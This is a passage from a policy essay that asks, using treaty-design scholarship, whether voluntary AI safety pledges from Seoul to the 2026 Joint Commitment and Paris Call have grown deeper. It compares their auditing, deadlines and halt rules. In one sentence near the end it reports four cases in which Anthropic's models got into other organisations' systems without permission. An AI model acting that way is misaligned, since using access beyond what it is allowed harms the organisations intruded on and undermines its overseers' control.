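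Changes to the frameworks are harder to interpret. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its general promise to pause. That timing is consistent with fines discouraging demanding promises, but Anthropic gave competition as its main reason. In early 2025, months before California passed the law, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had also made some of their safeguards depend on what rivals did. Fines may have contributed to the later changes, but they can't have started the trend.

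The evidence from the EU's code is also mixed. Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign, citing legal uncertainty, although it had published a framework under the voluntary Seoul commitments. Mistral signed the code but never published the framework it had promised in Seoul. xAI's latest framework follows the code and is firmer about risky releases than the 2025 version. When a law sets criteria for what a framework must contain, a company has less room to respond to a penalty by promising less.

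A better test is now possible because Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks in December 2025, just before California's fines began. Researchers could score the same companies again and check whether those covered by the law had replaced firm promises with vague ones more often than companies too small to be covered. With so few companies, only a large difference would mean much.

I doubt that the present American fines have had much effect, since a fine too small to deter companies from breaking promises is usually also too small to deter them from making promises. Companies would be more likely to promise less if a state raised the fines sharply but still let them write whatever they liked in their frameworks. A legal minimum for the content would reduce that risk, because a company could no longer avoid the fine by removing its commitments.

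### The defence of shallow pledges

Even a pledge that changes little at first can make later legislation easier. When California passed SB 53 in September 2025, companies had been writing safety frameworks for two years. Legislators could require a kind of document that already existed, and companies could hardly argue that it was impossible to produce. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

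It is less clear how much credit the Seoul commitments deserve. State Senator Scott Wiener proposed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, and that bill already required developers to write their own safety protocols. He based SB 53's disclosure rules on advice from experts convened by the governor, according to his announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The experts and legislators could draw on the frameworks that companies had published, but three of those predated the summit.

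Borrowing from voluntary pledges can also lead to a weaker law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and later signed SB 53, which was narrower and let companies decide what to put in their frameworks. After the Hugging Face hack, Wiener said settling for the narrower law had been a mistake. Without the companies' frameworks as a model, California might have passed a stricter law or none at all.

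## Do shallow commitments grow deeper?

Companies could also strengthen their pledges without waiting for a legislature. Some treaty scholars expect states to do this often, starting with something easy, getting to know the problem and one another, and later agreeing to more. AI companies have been signing pledges for almost three and a half years, long enough for a first look at whether their pledges are getting stronger in the same way.

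### The hopeful theory

Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, calls supporters of this theory transformationalists, because they think that belonging to an agreement transforms what a state wants. Its officials attend meetings, learn how serious the problem is, hear other states' reasons and gradually come to prefer stricter rules. George Downs, the lead author of the 1996 paper on compliance, was a critic of the theory, but he set out its four rules for designing an agreement:

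1. Admit every state, or nearly every state, including those with little interest in cooperating.
2. Begin with soft obligations that contain few targets or dates.
3. Require near unanimity for decisions, so that a majority can't impose stricter terms on the rest.
4. Deal with lapses through negotiation and avoid coercion.

Transformationalists think penalties do harm because they discourage reluctant states from joining and make members defensive when they should be sharing information. Some would even replace the word "noncompliance" with "implementation". Chayes and Chayes had made the milder claim that penalties were seldom worth the trouble.

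*New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance* (de Búrca, Keohane and Sabel, 2013) describes a related approach, in which members continually revise their practices and let others take part. By this reasoning, companies' freedom to revise their Seoul safety frameworks could be a strength, but only if they compare results and tighten the rules that turn out to be too weak.

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal made a more cautious case in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). They call law hard when it is binding and precise and gives a third party the power to interpret and apply it. Law is softer when it is weaker in any of these respects. Soft law takes less time to negotiate, and it lets parties who can't foresee how a problem will develop avoid locking themselves into rules they may regret. It can be a step towards hard law, but Abbott and Snidal thought it was sometimes the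 better choice in its own right, so a pledge that stays soft has not necessarily failed.

The White House and Seoul commitments closely fit the transformationalist design. Together they had many signatories, only one firm date and no penalties. Each company set its own thresholds, so no company could outvote another on how much risk to accept. If the transformationalist theory is right, this should have been a good start toward deeper commitments.

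### Fifty environmental agreements

Downs and two colleagues looked at the fifty environmental agreements in a United Nations register that were in force and that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions, or only non-binding arbitration. Five had wording too vague to classify, such as a right to take "appropriate action". The other ten provided for a specific sanction or procedure, fines, or enforcement in domestic courts.

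They then scored each agreement for enforcement and for depth. The correlation between the two was 0.74 (1 would be a perfect match), so deeper agreements generally had stronger enforcement. Downs took this as a sign that states will not accept demanding terms unless they can punish cheats.

The measure doesn't quite support that conclusion. Downs scored depth by how far behaviour had changed since signing, not by how much the text required. If penalties make states comply, agreements with penalties will score as deeper even when the texts are equally demanding. His baseline was also only what states were doing on the day they signed. Downs called the scores crude and the data "a small first step".

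Fourteen of the fifty agreements had followed all four of the hopeful theory's design rules. Seven others had started with fewer members and much stronger enforcement, then admitted more states over time. On Downs's scale, the median of these seven was 53 percent deeper than the median transformationalist agreement, and the difference remained after he allowed for the number of members. Nearly a third of the transformationalist agreements seemed to have achieved nothing.

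The stricter agreements also grew. Their membership rose by an average of 308 percent, so one that started with ten members would have ended with about 41. This counts against the fear that penalties keep states away for good. But a small club can grow by a large percentage more easily than an agreement that nearly everyone joined at the start, and one or two cases can dominate an average of seven. The states that founded the strict agreements may also have been keener to act in the first place. And more than two thirds of the soft agreements did achieve something. With Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom, Downs took the criticism further in *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design* (2000), subtitled *Triumph of Hope or Experience?*

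Downs also doubted that discussion was the usual reason states changed their minds. Governments banned oil-based drilling fluids in the north-east Atlantic after companies had developed water-based ones. The United States could lead on protecting the ozone layer partly because its chemical producers had found substitutes for CFCs and stood to gain from a ban. Years of talks over Cyprus and between the two Koreas had moved the parties very little. Downs accepted that discussion can change preferences, but wanted to know how often and under what conditions.

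Starting small doesn't always work either, because the founding members have to gain something substantial even while others stay out. A ban on land mines meets that condition, because many of the mines lie in countries willing to sign. A ban on missile-defence research signed only by developing countries would not meet it, because those countries weren't doing the research.

### More members or stronger terms?

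If everyone has to accept the same terms, those terms can only be as demanding as the least willing member will accept. Suppose three companies do no outside testing now and would accept at most 12, 8 and 2 weeks of it per model. A common standard can't exceed 2 weeks, which gives 6 weeks of testing in total. If the two more willing companies go ahead alone, they can agree on 8 weeks each, or 16 in total.

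In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), Michael Gilligan argued that this supposed trade-off depends on assuming that every member must adopt the same policy. If members can have different obligations, a reluctant newcomer need not weaken the terms for the rest. In the example, each company could promise as much as it would accept, for a total of 22 weeks, and none would have to stay out.

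Tailored terms fit better than a single agreement but take far more negotiating, as Thompson and Verdier point out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*. A single agreement wastes incentives, they note, because it offers the same deal to states with very different compliance costs. The extra negotiating should be manageable with six or even twenty AI companies, but competition is a bigger obstacle. The company that would accept 12 weeks may do so only if its rivals do nearly as much, and then neither separate terms nor a small club will get it to agree to 12 weeks.

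Some AI pledges are already tailored to each company. The White House's September 2023 text used each new signatory's own best model as the benchmark for its models. The Seoul commitments went further and let each company set its own thresholds. But Gilligan's argument works only if somebody holds each member to a level that requires something of it, and nobody did that in Seoul. The Seoul commitments had no common risk limit, so they could attract twenty signatories without weakening one.

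### The pledges of 2026

At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, developers promised to share aggregated data about how people use AI and to test how well models work in more languages. These aims are useful, especially for poorer countries, but they don't build on the Seoul promises about severe risks.

The next pledge on those risks was the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. It fills two pages. As Mascellino describes it, each company should have four layers of control:

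1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff have fixed any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

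The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters "this is a start". His remark fits the transformationalist view that shallow commitments can grow deeper. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced any means of enforcing it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the risks.

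In October the president's AI task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In December the companies accepted dates, which the September text had lacked. By 31 December 2026 each should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of its board committee (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The December list includes SpaceX in place of xAI.

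The deadlines make it much easier to check whether a company has kept its promises, but they cover only the first steps. A company can hire an auditor a month before it has any standards to audit against, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but reports that the consequences of missing them, if any, are unknown.

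People who audit technology companies have complained that the accord needs rules for auditors too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the gap a "giant loophole". Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both pieces come from firms that sell audits and could benefit from rules that exclude cheaper rivals. But their concern is reasonable, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor has a reason to choose a lenient one. An auditor for the environmental standard ISO 14001 can withhold a certificate, and nobody has announced an equivalent for AI.

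Six weeks later, on 9 November, six countries (France, Canada, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland and Bahrain) and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). The signatories declared that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone (Government.nl, 2026, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*). The companies promised mechanisms for shutting systems down, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The declaration contains no deadlines or common limits on risk.

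The Dumfries House Principles followed on 4 December. King Charles had brought AI leaders together in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, ran the talks that followed. The ten principles include human control, fairness, care for the environment and models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". LaCasse, relying on the BBC, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. But the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes companies only as participants in the drafting. The foundation also says the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. It is therefore hard to tell which companies have committed to the principles, or what they have committed to do.

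### Stronger on auditing, weaker on halting

The table compares the five pledges that deal with safety in general or with severe risks. It has no column for penalties because nobody has announced a penalty for breaking any of them.

| Pledge | Precision | Deadline | Outside checking | Halt rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Mixed: eight promises, some specific | None | Outside experts help to look for flaws | None |
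| Seoul, May 2024 | Fairly high on what to publish, low on how much risk is too much | February 2025 for frameworks | Companies explain what part outsiders play, "if at all" | Yes, above thresholds that each company sets |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Names four layers of control, with few details | December 2026 and January 2027, added later | An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls | None |
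| Paris Call, November 2026 | Low | None | Testing "where appropriate" | Shutdown mechanisms, but no common risk limit |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Low: ten broad principles | None announced | None announced | None announced |

The terms on outside checking have clearly deepened. The earlier texts required little more than letting outsiders help find flaws. Under the Joint Commitment, an outsider should judge whether the company's own controls work, and the company has a date for hiring one.

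How much the accord changes depends on what the companies would have done anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced arrangements with embedded evaluators within about seven weeks of signing, so either the accord worked quickly or they had already planned much of this work. For companies covered by Illinois's audit law, the accord may mainly bring forward an audit they would have needed in 2028. It probably requires more of signatories that have given outsiders little access so far.

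The texts have become weaker on halting. Only the Seoul commitments include a pledge to pause. Under the Joint Commitment, companies should fix the faults they find, but they don't promise to hold a model back in the meantime. A shutdown mechanism like the one in the Paris Call is valuable in an emergency, but without a risk limit, the company decides when to use it. The Dumfries principles recommend "prudence at the frontier".

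None of these later texts cancels the Seoul pledge. But companies and their hosts passed up three opportunities in ten weeks to repeat it, soon after the heads of several leading developers had publicly supported slowing down.

Downs's condition for starting small helps explain the difference. A small group of companies can make progress on auditing by itself, whereas a halt rule needs nearly all the leading developers. If five companies accept serious audits and a sixth refuses, the five still have safer models than before. But if the sixth carries on while the others halt, it may win the race, and much of the danger remains. An audit also costs a company far less than giving up a product.

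Trust built up in Seoul probably did not produce the new terms. Mascellino connects the accord's wording on hacking to incidents at three of its signatories, including four cases in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems without permission. This resembles the changes Downs described, in which events and technology had more influence than discussion. Transformationalists could fairly answer that the earlier pledges helped make the new terms possible, since companies with written frameworks and some experience of outside testers have something for an auditor to examine. These explanations could both be true, and five texts with different hosts are too few to separate their effects.

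Membership has changed as well. Six of the 26 companies that signed the White House or Seoul commitments also signed the Joint Commitment. Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection, which were among the White House's original seven signatories, did not. No Chinese, Korean or Emirati company signed either, which is less surprising in an agreement with the US government. Google and Meta signed in Washington but not in Paris, and Microsoft and Mistral did the reverse.

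The Joint Commitment is closer in size to the small agreements in Downs's sample, but it lacks the enforcement that distinguished them. Companies can also choose among several texts, so one that dislikes a set of terms can sign another and still appear cooperative.

### How to recognise real progress

A pledge has deepened if it requires more than earlier pledges on the same subject, if this is more than companies would have done anyway, and if they then do it. The Joint Commitment has met only the first condition so far, and only on auditing. During 2027, outsiders could look for the following:

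- Each of the six companies has named its auditor and published what the auditor may examine.
- Auditors see test results and models that only staff can use, as well as written policies.
- The public can read the main findings, including unfavourable ones.
- A company has delayed or changed a product because of an auditor's finding.
- Companies outside the original six have accepted the same terms.

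The delayed product would be by far the best evidence, because it is the only item on the list that would surely require a company to give up something it wanted. A shared rule for when to halt, with a threshold that companies don't each set for themselves, would be an even larger step.

Pledges have stopped growing deeper if companies keep signing new ones that add nothing to the old. One way to check is to remove from each new text whatever the signatories had already promised, then see whether the rest would require them to act differently. Very little of the Dumfries House Principles would pass this test. The Paris promise of outside testing "where appropriate" is no firmer than the Seoul promise, made two and a half years earlier, to assess risks during training "as appropriate".

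This fits Downs's argument that negotiators often choose vague words on purpose because they can't agree on precise ones. If he is right, more meetings will not easily clear up the vagueness, since the underlying disagreement remains. The same would be true of the Joint Commitment if, a year from now, the auditors had confirmed only that each company has a safety team and a policy.

It is too early to conclude that AI companies' commitments have grown deeper. Downs himself expected the first agreements in a new field to be little more than statements of principle, and expected enforcement to matter more decades later. The ozone agreements deepened within two years, but the WTO came nearly half a century after the first GATT agreement. If AI models keep improving at the present rate, companies may not have decades to deepen their commitments.

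Replacement by law is a separate outcome, which occurs when a binding rule covers the same conduct as a pledge and a public authority can punish a breach, whether or not the pledge remains on paper. State and European laws have already replaced parts of the safety frameworks in this way. According to LaCasse, Trump still opposes federal legislation, but Democrats will lead the next Congress, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Bill Gates have all put forward proposals. Gates wants a separate AI regulator.

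A new law would support the hopeful theory only if the pledges had made it easier to pass or improved its content. Evidence for that would include legislators copying the pledges' terms, or companies dropping their opposition because they already complied. If a law followed a disaster and the pledges had no influence on it, it would count against the theory. A law can also be shallower than the promise it replaces. If Congress enacted the Joint Commitment's four layers unchanged, companies would face federal penalties over outside audits for the first time, but they would still have no legal duty to halt a dangerous model.
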